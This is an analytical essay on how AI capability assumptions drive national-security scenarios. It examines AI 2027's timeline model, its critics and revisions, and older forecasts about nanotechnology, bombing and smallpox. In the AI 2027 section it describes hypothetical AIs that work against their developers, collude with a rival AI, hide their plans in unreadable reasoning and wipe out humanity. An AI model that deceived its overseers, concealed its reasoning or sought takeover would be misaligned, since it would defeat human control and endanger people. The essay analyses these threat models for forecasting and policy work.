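In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, ran a workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people from government, AI research and industry considered five scenarios for 2030 that were deliberately based on different assumptions about AI. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, suggests a different response to each scenario.

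| AI in 2030 | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| About as capable as today's, but easier to control | Encourage adoption; strengthen cyber defences |
| Advanced, but short of AGI | Manage disruption; coordinate regulation |
| Two or more controllable superintelligences | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of war |
| One controllable superintelligence | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
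| One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Cooperate internationally to prevent anyone from building them |

The advice depends on how capable AI is assumed to become. A government that expects AI to stall would encourage people to use it, while one that expects an uncontrollable superintelligence would try to stop its development. The advice also depends on how many superintelligences there are and whether anyone can control them, which is how the last three scenarios differ. Those three scenarios all call for international cooperation, although an agreement to avoid war would be quite different from a ban on building superintelligence.

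One way to test the other exercises' findings is to ask whether they would still hold if the AI were weaker or stronger. If the AI in Robot Insurgency could break into only badly defended networks, officials would still need to know which infrastructure was most vulnerable and how to trace an attack, because human hackers attack infrastructure too. They would have little use for a plan to fight a runaway AI with electromagnetic pulses. If the AI were stronger, backups would help only if it couldn't reach them, and isolating infected data centres would achieve little if it had already copied itself to thousands of others.

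The thefts in Intelligence Rising give companies a good reason to protect their models, but the strength of that reason depends on what the models can do. The theft of a model that could design weapons would be a disaster. Theft would hardly matter if progress stalled and anyone could download an equally good model for free.

The interior ministry's two teams would get a similar result. Some measures suit only one kind of AI, since a register of data centres is of little use against an AI that runs on any ordinary computer, and cutting off whole networks may be unnecessary against one that needs a data centre. But in both exercises, someone has to order a private company to disconnect its machines at short notice. If the players discover that no official has the legal power to do this, the ministry can fix that problem without deciding which AI to expect.

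## How far assumed capabilities decide the result: the case of AI 2027

To learn how much an assumption matters, we have to change it and see whether the scenario's ending changes. Few scenarios allow this, because their authors don't publish their reasons for the capabilities they give the AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was published with the calculations and code behind its dates. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks, and a few checked the work closely. The story begins in mid-2025, so we can now compare about a year and a half of it with events.

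### Two endings, one set of powers

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an imaginary American company that builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. In early 2026 a model called Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's work on better training methods 50 per cent faster than it would be without AI. Agent-2 raises this to three times the speed without AI in January 2027, and Chinese spies steal it a month later. Agent-3, which arrives in March, programs better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, and AI 2027 treats these as equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. Even then, research goes only four times as fast as it would without AI, because programming isn't the only thing that limits it.

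By the end of 2027, AI is better than people at every task, and OpenBrain's staff have found signs that a later model, Agent-4, is working against them. A small committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 for fear of falling behind China. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves its own goals, the successor makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 their joint replacement, Consensus-1, wipes out humanity with engineered diseases and drones. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee stops using Agent-4, the company builds AIs whose reasoning people can read, and humanity survives.

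The team wrote the race ending first and says it wasn't aiming for any particular outcome. It then wrote the second ending to show a more hopeful result from roughly the same premises. Comparing the two is a small sensitivity analysis, a method that changes assumptions one by one to see which decide the result. Changing the committee's decision reverses the ending, so that decision matters a great deal within the story. But the AI is about equally powerful in both versions when the committee decides, so the comparison can't show how much the result depends on the AI's power.

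The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people when writing the scenario. Neither could show whether a model like Agent-2 will exist in February 2027, so the team had to set its dates some other way.

### Whether the dates or the models came first

The website includes research supplements on when superhuman AI will arrive, how fast it will then improve, how much computing power companies will have, what goals AIs will develop and how well companies can guard their models. Kokotajlo has since explained that the team did this research and wrote the story side by side for months, rather than fitting the story to finished research, and that the scenario used the year 2027 from the start.

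The year 2027 was originally Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI, meaning he thought AGI was as likely to arrive before then as after. He based it on arguments about training AI to act as an agent and on a crude early version of the timeline model. Later modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028. The team considered shifting the story by a year but decided that this would take a lot of time and change none of the implications. Kokotajlo says they would have rewritten it if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

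Other supplements had more influence. The story used the forecasts of computing power directly, and the work on goals determined what its AIs would want. A commentator compared the timeline model to a rough calculation to check that a belief isn't crazy. Kokotajlo called the comparison "somewhat accurate" but thought it undersold the work.

Starting from a judgement and then checking it is not dishonest, but the check adds little confidence when the people doing it choose the inputs and already know roughly what answer they expect. Scott Alexander, a co-author, was fairly modest about the date when he introduced the scenario on Astral Codex Ten. He suggested reading it as about an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another co-author,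 says that a detailed story gives people something specific to examine, even though it is less likely to come true than a vague one.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The timeline model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines this as an AI that can do the coding work of a leading AI company's best engineer thirty times as fast and more cheaply.

The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's time horizons, measured at 80 per cent reliability, from a starting point of 15 minutes in early 2025. The forecasters had to decide how long the horizon must become before an AI counts as a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years of human work, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks. They also had to decide the shape of the curve. Each gave about 40 per cent probability to a constant doubling time and about 40 per cent to one that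 shrinks by 10 per cent with each doubling.

A simplified example shows how much the shape matters. Suppose an AI can do one-hour tasks today and its horizon doubles every seven months. A work-month is about 167 hours, which takes 7.4 doublings, or 52 months. A work-year of 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings, or 77 months. If each doubling instead takes 10 per cent less time than the last, then n doublings take

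7 + 7 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.9² + … = 70 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The AI now reaches work-month tasks after 38 months and work-year tasks after 48. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds 70 months. By then the AI can do tasks of any length, including ones that would take a person a million years.

The next table gives the number of months until the AI reaches a work-year, for different starting horizons and curves.

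| Horizon today | Steady doubling | Each doubling 5% shorter | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 77 | 60 | 48 |
| 30 minutes | 84 | 64 | 50 |
| 1 second | 159 | 96 | 64 |

Halving the length of task that AI is assumed to manage today delays the date when it can do tasks that take a person a work-year by two to seven months, while switching from steady doubling to the fastest growth curve brings that date forward by 29 months. An AI that can manage only one-second tasks today reaches work-year tasks sooner on the fastest curve than an AI that can already do hour-long tasks does on the steady one. A forecast based on a perfect measurement of today's AI could therefore still be wrong by years if it assumes the wrong curve.

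The doubling time matters more. If it were four months instead of seven, steady doubling would reach a work-year in 44 months. METR had reported seven months for 2019 to 2024 and four months since then, so the forecasters also had to judge which period was the better guide.

### What a critic found in the code

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a critique of the timeline model. The model's faster curve has the same flaw as the curve in the example. With the team's central figures, it reaches infinity after 45 months wherever it starts. The team had allowed for uncertainty in many of its numbers, but not in the starting horizon or the 10 per cent by which each doubling time shrinks. When someone changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because the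 simulation also included slower curves.

The team expected doublings to speed up because progress had recently been faster, and because going from week-long tasks to year-long ones might require fewer new skills than going from hour-long tasks to week-long ones. The critic replied that a recent speed-up fits many different curves, and that long tasks could be harder for AI because there are fewer examples to learn from. The team had also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. But shorter delays make progress look faster than it is, so this was evidence against a speed-up, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

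The critic also found that the team had added a speed-up to every curve, including the one labelled "exponential", to account for AI helping with research. When applied to past years, the formula for this speed-up implied that AI research had accelerated much more since 2022 than Jurkovic himself believed.

The forecasters preferred their second method, which first estimates when AI will beat the best humans on the machine learning test RE-Bench, then adds time for the skills the test leaves out. The write-up included a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had entered themselves, which differed considerably from the fitted ones. Lifland said the curve had informed his estimate. The method therefore relied less on data and more on personal judgement than a casual reader would think.

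The critic fitted two curves to METR's results to show how little the data constrained the forecast. Both matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With only 11 data points, almost any gently bending curve would fit.

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes and promised corrections. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and they challenged critics to build a better model. Lifland at first thought the critique would not change their median forecast much, but later added that it might. In July 2025 the team announced changes that moved the median a year and a half later.

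Both sides were partly right. The critique showed that the model gave little support to a 2027 date for superhuman coding beyond the judgement that went into it, but it didn't show that the date was implausible. Several of the curves the critic drew to illustrate the problem also reached superhuman coding before 2030, although the critic endorsed none of them.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) have since conceded, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that disagreement over how sharply the time-horizon trend bends can lead to "vastly different predictions". They add that nobody knows which horizon would be long enough for an AI to replace a company's programmers. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds programmers up. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. Doubling that gain makes them twice as fast, and doubling it again makes them three times as fast.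 This measure is closer to what the team wants to predict, but extrapolating it still requires an assumption about how long the doublings will continue.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

Besides dates, AI 2027 makes assumptions about how Agent-3 thinks, and its endings also depend on these. Current models do much of their reasoning in words, which people can read. Agent-3 instead passes long lists of numbers from one step to the next. AI 2027 estimates that this could carry more than a thousand times as much information as a word. OpenBrain's staff can then no longer read the reasoning directly and have to ask the AI to summarise it.

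As far as the team knew when it wrote the story, the leading companies had not adopted this method. The team expected the method to become worthwhile by April 2027. *AI 2027* acknowledges that if the first AIs to automate research still reason in mostly honest English, people will notice misbehaviour more easily and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic". An engineering choice could thus decide whether the committee in the story has good evidence against Agent-4 or only suspicions. *AI 2027* also mentions other routes to the same problem. For example, companies might train models to write nice-looking reasoning, and the models might learn to hide things in it.

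### When only one side gets stronger

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay about where they are. He largely leaves the dates aside. Rodney Brooks had made a similar complaint about "Hollywood scenarios", but Buterin points to a contradiction inside the story. In its pessimistic version, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, so people in 2030 should be much harder to kill with a new disease than people were in 2025.

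Buterin suggests cleaning indoor air, detecting infections within hours and strengthening people's immune systems. He guesses that these could cut the spread of an airborne disease by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, which multiply to 18, and puts the combined factor at perhaps 10 to 20. He says that would be enough to stop even measles. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so the reduction would have to be near the top of his range, and nearly everyone would need the protection. He doesn't expect humanity to come through a biological attack unharmed, but he thinks a good chance that the attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose.

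Buterin's argument about computer security is similar. If only the attacker has a superintelligent tool for finding flaws, the attacker will find plenty, but software developers who have one too can fix the flaws before release. He admits that he is more optimistic about this than most experts. But he argues that if a hundred million superintelligent copies can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence must be weaker than AI 2027 assumes. The AISI tests described earlier don't settle this, because nobody was defending the network.

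The third danger he considers is an AI so persuasive that people give up on defending themselves. Someone facing it alone might well lose, but might hold out with help from a slightly weaker AI loyal to them. If everything important happens within a few years, he thinks it may be enough for politicians, civil servants and key engineers to have such help.

All these defences require a defender who is independent of the leading AI and not too far behind it. AI 2027 partly explains why there isn't one. Once OpenBrain's AI speeds up research fiftyfold, the company's two-month lead over its Chinese rival equals more than eight years of ordinary research, so a small lead in time can become a large lead in power. The Chinese AI might still have been a counterweight, but in the race ending it joins forces with the American one. The imbalance follows from the scenario's assumptions about speed and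 the AIs' goals, but these don't explain why defences would benefit so little from the technology that cured ageing.

The AI Futures Project also explored a less one-sided future in January 2026, when its blog published a piece by Steven Veld about superhuman AIs competing for control. Having several such AIs would not necessarily make people safer, because the AIs might fight over the world or divide it among themselves. Buterin's version makes assumptions too, namely that the defenders' AIs will be loyal and that people will install the defences in time. He concedes that many of his proposals would be hard to deploy quickly, and says his arguments become stronger the later superintelligence arrives.

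Assuming that defence is possible changes only some of the policy advice. Buterin still wants to slow down superintelligence, make AIs behave well and require AI companies to be more open. But it becomes riskier to help one well-meaning company or country get far ahead, or to keep powerful AI out of public hands, because either would leave everyone else unable to resist if the leader's AI went wrong. A reader who thinks defence is impossible would naturally worry most about who wins the race and whether the winning AI is benevolent. Buterin's assumption gives more reason to spend on air filters and secure software.

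### The score so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in AI 2027. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

The accuracy of the predictions varied a lot by subject. AI 2027 predicted that the best model would score 85 per cent on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5 per cent, up from 72 per cent when the prediction was made. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The authors judged most of their descriptions of the period correct, including their description of AI agents as impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.

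For time horizons, the grade depends heavily on which forecast is used for comparison. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the team had displayed on its website. The model had not produced that curve, a mistake that the physicist's questions had helped to reveal.

The team also overestimated how much AI would help researchers, mainly because its starting estimate was too high. The AI Futures Project explains that when the team made that estimate, METR had not yet published its study of programmers who became slower when they used AI. The team now thinks AI helped about as much in late 2025 as they had originally estimated for the start of that year.

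The authors assigned these grades themselves. *AI 2027 Tracker* describes a public tracker of the predictions run by someone unconnected to the team, but the tracker uses the team's grades as one of its reference points, so it isn't a fully independent check.

### Estimates that went out and came back

The authors have changed their forecasts repeatedly. The next table shows Kokotajlo's median dates, but they are not all for the same milestone. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" could replace the human researchers as well.

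| When he gave the estimate | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the 2025 estimates of when AGI will arrive, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports the move to mid-2028. Newspapers described the December 2025 revision as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team now expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Within a year, the team's estimate was back at 2027.

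The main cause was the redacted study of Anthropic mentioned earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which took a small team 11 weeks. The team estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the story reaches five months later. Three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their own model.

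The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the acceleration could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the test scores are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. The redactions cover most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the reasoning.

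The authors then extended the new trend in several ways. Their model, once adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, and a simple extension of how much AI researchers say AI helps them gave mid-2028. These dates are close together compared with the physicist's curves, which ranged from less than a year to never, but they all assume that the recent acceleration is real and will continue. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He warns that small changes in acceleration can shift the dates dramatically, as the doubling example also shows.

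### What the early predictions can support

AI 2027 bases its forecast through 2026 largely on extending straight lines, and describes it as much more uncertain after that, when AI starts to speed up AI research. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything. AI 2027 says this could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, so it could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

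Most of the 2025 results are weak evidence about that later period. Suppose one person expects AI to reach superintelligence in 2027 and another expects progress to stall in 2028. Both would have predicted roughly the same test scores and revenue for 2025, so accurate predictions for that year can't settle their disagreement. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* agrees that a superhuman coder is on the way but treats this as only the first hurdle for the scenario.

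The acceleration at Anthropic is more useful evidence, because people who expected AI to help little with research would not have predicted it. Until recently, the authors had less evidence. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, says they asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI helpers but no extra computing power. Most said somewhat faster, and the team calculated that such gains would compound into superintelligence in about a year.

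Suppose a reader gave that rapid takeoff a 20 per cent chance, and thought the pace was six times as likely to double by late 2026 if the takeoff was coming as if it was not. Learning of the doubling would move the odds from 1:4 to 6:4, raising the probability to 60 per cent. If the true acceleration is close to a factor of 1.1, the reader should reverse most of that increase.

Even a confirmed acceleration would be evidence only about speed, not about whether the resulting AI will have hostile goals, whether it could defeat every government at once, or how a president and a committee will behave. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was weaker on institutions than on models.

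### Sorting the conclusions

Some conclusions of the scenario would fail if the AI were weaker, others if it arrived more slowly. A few would hold either way.

| Conclusion | Depends on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile leading AI can kill everyone | Capability | It must be stronger than all defenders together |
| Only the leading AI's goals matter | Capability | Other AIs must be too weak, or unwilling, to check it |
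| Staff can't read what the AI is planning | Capability | It must reason in a form people can't follow, or hide its plans |
| A lead of a few months is decisive | Timing | Slower progress gives rivals and defenders time to catch up |
| A small committee decides for everyone | Timing | Over ten years, voters, courts and parliaments could act |
| A company can't confirm that its AI has learned its rules | Neither | Current training methods already have this problem |
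| Outsiders don't know what the best internal models can do | Neither | Companies already withhold models and evidence |

The division isn't exact, since faster progress also makes the leading AI stronger relative to its rivals. A slower version of the story could still end badly if people wasted the extra time.

The advice to slow down is hard to place in the table. Buterin supports it although he expects superintelligence later than AI 2027 predicts and thinks people could defend themselves against it, so the advice doesn't require the scenario's exact assumptions. But it does require some chance that dangerous AI is coming, and a reader who is sure that progress will soon stall would see little reason to accept the delay. Requiring companies to let outsiders examine their internal models needs less agreement about the future. Such a reader would disagree with AI 2027 about what those models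 will soon be able to do, and an examination would help to show which view is right.

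## What scenarios about other hypothetical technologies got right and wrong

It is too early to judge the later parts of AI 2027, but enough time has passed to check most of the older forecasts and scenarios about molecular machines, brain implants, bomber fleets, nuclear weapons and smallpox attacks. These cases show what happens to a conclusion when the assumption behind it is false. They can't show how often such work succeeds, because people remember the ones that went spectacularly right or wrong.

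### Molecular nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecular machines that would build almost any object by putting atoms in position. He thought they were possible mainly because living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosomes that make proteins. An assembler could also copy itself. In one of Drexler's examples, this takes 1,000 seconds, so one assembler becomes about 69 billion after 36 doublings in ten hours. Within two days the copies would outweigh the Earth, although Drexler added that they would run out of raw materials long before then.

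Drexler's book became famous for its warning that escaped assemblers, able to feed on almost anything, could turn the living world to dust in days, an outcome known as "grey goo". He wanted the democracies to develop assemblers first and use their lead to build defences, much as some people now advise about AI. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an American group founded in 2002, worried more about arms races and economic upheaval. According to Nordmann, one of its main tenets was that if molecular manufacturing could arrive within 20 to 50 years, people needed to prepare for global abundance and reorganise their economies. The Center expected the technology to arrive almost certainly by 2025.

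Nobody has built an assembler. Ribosomes assemble proteins in water, but Drexler's scenario required machines that could assemble nearly anything. The chemist Richard Smalley doubted that any tool could pick up and release single atoms at will. Living cells also give little support to the grey goo scenario. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, almost as fast as Drexler imagined assemblers copying themselves, but they haven't consumed the planet, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. In 2004 Drexler and the Center's director of research argued that a molecular factory would not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild, so grey goo was unlikely to arise by accident.

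Stories about assemblers didn't help regulators assess the very small particles that manufacturers were putting into sunscreen, paint and food, because these particles don't build or copy anything. Toxicologists weren't sure that the particles were safe. In 2008 researchers found that long carbon nanotubes caused inflammation in mice similar to that caused by asbestos. Since 2013 the European Union has required labels on cosmetics that contain nanomaterials. In 2022 it banned the white colouring titanium dioxide from food, because its experts could not rule out that the particles damage DNA.

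The stories about grey goo may have helped indirectly. In 2003, shortly after newspapers reported that the Prince of Wales was worried about it, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their 2004 report found no evidence that self-copying machines were on the way and recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances.

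Nordmann wanted more checks of this kind. According to Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, he supported a call for an academy report on whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility and wanted historians and statisticians to examine claims about exponential growth. Such a report can still leave the main question open. The US National Research Council looked at molecular manufacturing in 2006 and concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate the machines might become.

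### Brain implants

Nordmann also mocked a projection about brain-computer interfaces, which let paralysed people control a computer with signals from the brain. Workshop participants noted that these devices sent 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 by 2006. They suggested that if progress continued at a similar rate, by 2020 people might communicate this way about as fast as they speak.

The date depends on what "a similar rate" means. Nordmann counts 40 bits as five letters, or eight bits per letter. People speak at about 150 words a minute, which is roughly 900 characters with spaces, or 7,200 bits. If the speed had kept rising by 9.5 bits a minute each year, it would have reached 173 bits a minute, or about 22 letters, by 2020. If it had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would have matched natural speech around 2013. To match speech in 2020, it would have had to double about every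 22 months. That is close to the two-year doubling period of Moore's law, which fits Nordmann's suspicion that the workshop had borrowed its trend from the computer industry.

In 2021 a team led from Stanford University reported that a man paralysed from the neck down could write 90 characters a minute by imagining he was holding a pen. That was about a tenth of the speed of speech, but four times the speed that steady yearly gains would have produced. Two years later, another Stanford team reported 62 words a minute from a woman who could no longer speak clearly, though the computer got about one word in four wrong. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reduced errors to under 3 per cent for another patient, at around 32 words a minute.

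So the projection was too optimistic, but Nordmann was too dismissive. He wrote that no existing trend led from these devices to "a speech-like communication of thought", because a thought has meaning and nobody had found meanings in the brain. The successful devices avoided this problem by recording the brain's signals for moving a hand or mouth, so the computer only had to work out which letter or sound the patient was trying to make. Nordmann was right that nobody was close to reading thoughts in general, but patients did not need that to communicate much faster.

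He had also used the fear of mind-reading machines as an example of speculation out of touch with reality. In 2025 the Stanford researchers found that an implant could sometimes pick up words patients said silently to themselves. They tested a password that a patient could think to turn on the decoding. The privacy problem had become real, although only for a few people with electrodes in their brains.

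### The bombing of Britain

In the 1930s, British planners estimated how many people a German air attack would kill. They assumed each ton of bombs would cause 50 casualties, a third of them deaths, and based this mainly on a few raids on London in 1917 and 1918. Over the whole First World War, Germany had dropped about 300 tons on Britain and killed or injured around 4,800 people, or 16 per ton.

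By 1937 British planners expected a 60-day attack to kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million, as Richard Titmuss recounts in his official history, *Problems of Social Policy* (1950). At 50 casualties per ton, this implies 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day. Germany dropped roughly twice that weight on Britain over more than five years and killed about 60,000 civilians, so the planners had overestimated deaths per ton by a factor of about 20.

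The precautions that the estimates encouraged may explain part of the difference. The government handed out about 38 million gas masks in 1938, paid for household shelters, and moved about 1.5 million people out of the cities in the first days of September 1939. But they can't explain a factor of 20. Germany never used gas against British cities. More than half of the evacuees had gone home by January 1940, and a count in November 1940 found that most Londoners slept in neither a public nor a household shelter.

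The estimates also led the government to prepare for the wrong kind of disaster. Hospitals sent home about 140,000 patients, including some with infectious tuberculosis, to make room for air-raid casualties, and many of the beds then stood empty for months. The Ministry of Health issued a million burial forms. Psychiatrists warned of millions of cases of panic and hysteria, which did not occur. Officials had made far fewer plans for people who survived but lost their homes, and by May 1941 about one Londoner in six had been homeless at some point. Fear of bombing also influenced ministers when they gave way to Hitler at Munich in 1938, though historians disagree about how much.

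Nuclear planners later focused on one kind of attack in a similar way. Montgomery and Nelson repeat the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher's argument that 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for it encouraged the military to keep weapons ready to launch immediately, which made an accidental war more likely.

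### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Early in 1940 many physicists thought an atomic bomb was impossible, because ordinary uranium absorbs too many neutrons to sustain an explosive chain reaction. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, worked out what would happen with nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940), they told the British government that about a pound of it would be enough for a bomb.

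A chain reaction can grow only if the lump of uranium is so large that enough neutrons hit another nucleus before they escape. Frisch and Peierls calculated that the smallest sufficient radius was 0.8 times the average distance a neutron travels before a collision. That distance depends on the nucleus's "cross-section", which describes how large a target it presents. Nobody had measured this for uranium-235 and fast neutrons, so they assumed 10⁻²³ square centimetres. This gave an average distance of 2.6 centimetres and a critical radius of 2.1. At a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, the critical mass is then

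(4/3)π × 2.1³ × 15 ≈ 580 grams,

which they rounded to 600.

Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern figure for the critical mass as about 46 kilograms, 77 times Frisch and Peierls's estimate. Reed attributes the error to the cross-section they assumed, which Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, calls a conjecture. In Frisch and Peierls's formula, the radius is inversely proportional to the cross-section and the mass is proportional to the cube of the radius, so dividing the cross-section by 4.25 multiplies the critical mass by 77.

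The mistake mattered most for their claims about production. They thought that separating the uranium could take as little as several months, in a factory small enough to avoid attention. At the 100 grams a day they proposed, separating one kilogram for a bomb would take ten days, but separating 46 kilograms would take 15 months. Their separation method also failed with the uranium gas they had suggested. The United States had to build some of the largest factories in the world and did not have enough material for a uranium bomb until 1945.

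Frisch and Peierls's conclusions about the bomb's effects hardly depended on the critical mass. They wrote that no shelter available on a large scale would protect people, that wind would carry lethal radioactive material for miles, and that the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of another. They also recommended teams with instruments to find out where it was safe to go. These conclusions followed from the energy and radioactivity that fission releases, which physicists already understood fairly well. In *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), Reed calls the analysis "fundamentally sound".

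Frisch and Peierls said that the critical size was uncertain and that a larger one would make the bomb harder to build. They proposed settling the question by separating a small amount of uranium-235 and measuring it. They were overconfident in calling the critical size the only uncertainty, since they were also wrong about the method of separation. But readers could see which number to doubt and what would change if it was wrong.

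The memorandum led the government to set up a committee, whose 1941 report strongly influenced the American programme. Frisch and Peierls had recommended building a bomb mainly as a deterrent, in case Germany was building one. Germany never came close, and it had surrendered by the time the American bombs were ready. The United States dropped them on Japan, which had no such weapon to deter. Frisch and Peierls reasoned well about what the technology could do, but this did not control how governments used it.

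### Dark Winter

In June 2001, former officials and other public figures played Dark Winter, a tabletop exercise about a terrorist attack with smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated more than twenty years earlier. *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* (Barrett, 2006) lists the main assumptions. The attack infects 3,000 people in shopping malls in three cities, each patient infects ten others, 30 per cent of patients die, and the country has only 12 million usable doses of vaccine. The players, who did not know these assumptions, were told of 50 known or suspected cases on the first day, 2,000 on the sixth and 16,000 on the thirteenth, by which time the vaccine had run out. The exercise ended with a warning that cases would increase tenfold with each new generation of infections.

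Simple multiplication shows how much the result depends on the number of people each patient infects.

| Each patient infects | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 3 people | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 2 people | 3,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |

The top row matches the exercise's worst outcome, which Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* gives as three million infections and a million deaths. Health officials modelling an attack at about the same time used a much lower transmission rate. In *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) assumed that each patient infects three others, and considered even this higher than most historical averages. This rate affected their results more than any other number in the model. Without intervention,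 doubling it multiplied total cases after a year by more than a hundred.

The designers of Dark Winter estimated their figure from 34 European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973, allowing for 20 per cent of Americans being immune. One of these outbreaks was in Yugoslavia in 1972, where a pilgrim returning from Mecca is thought to have infected 11 people. Barrett points out that none of the 37 passengers on the pilgrim's bus or the 21 members of his household caught the disease. Kosovo had 5 per cent of Yugoslavia's population but 71 per cent of the cases, and it had poor clinics and many unvaccinated villagers. The players were not told about these conditions, or about outbreaks that doctors had contained quickly.

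J. Michael Lane, who had run the smallpox eradication programme at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told Scientific American that patients rarely infected more than two or three people. They became infectious only once they had symptoms, when most felt too ill to leave their beds. He called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would effectively isolate the sick.

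Later research mostly supports Lane, but shows that a rate of ten was possible. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) examined 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945. The first patients infected a median of two people each (range 0 to 38). The median was 12 in outbreaks centred on hospitals and 1 in those that stayed mainly in the community. It was 5 where doctors did not recognise the first case and 1 where they did. A secret attack would begin with unrecognised cases, so a high rate at the start is defensible. The same rate is much harder to defend over several generations of infection, after the whole country knows what to look for.

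The exercise may have influenced policy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the videotapes and asked for a briefing, according to Pitt Med, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld mentioned the exercise several times. In December 2002 the government announced a plan to vaccinate 400,000 to 500,000 health workers and other critical staff within 30 days. Watanabe's *Smallpox Vaccination Plan Is 'Kaput'--Or Is It?* reports that only 38,542 people had received the vaccine by the following October, partly because of fears about side effects. Lane had proposed vaccinating a similar number, about 40,000 first responders, and then the contacts of any patient.

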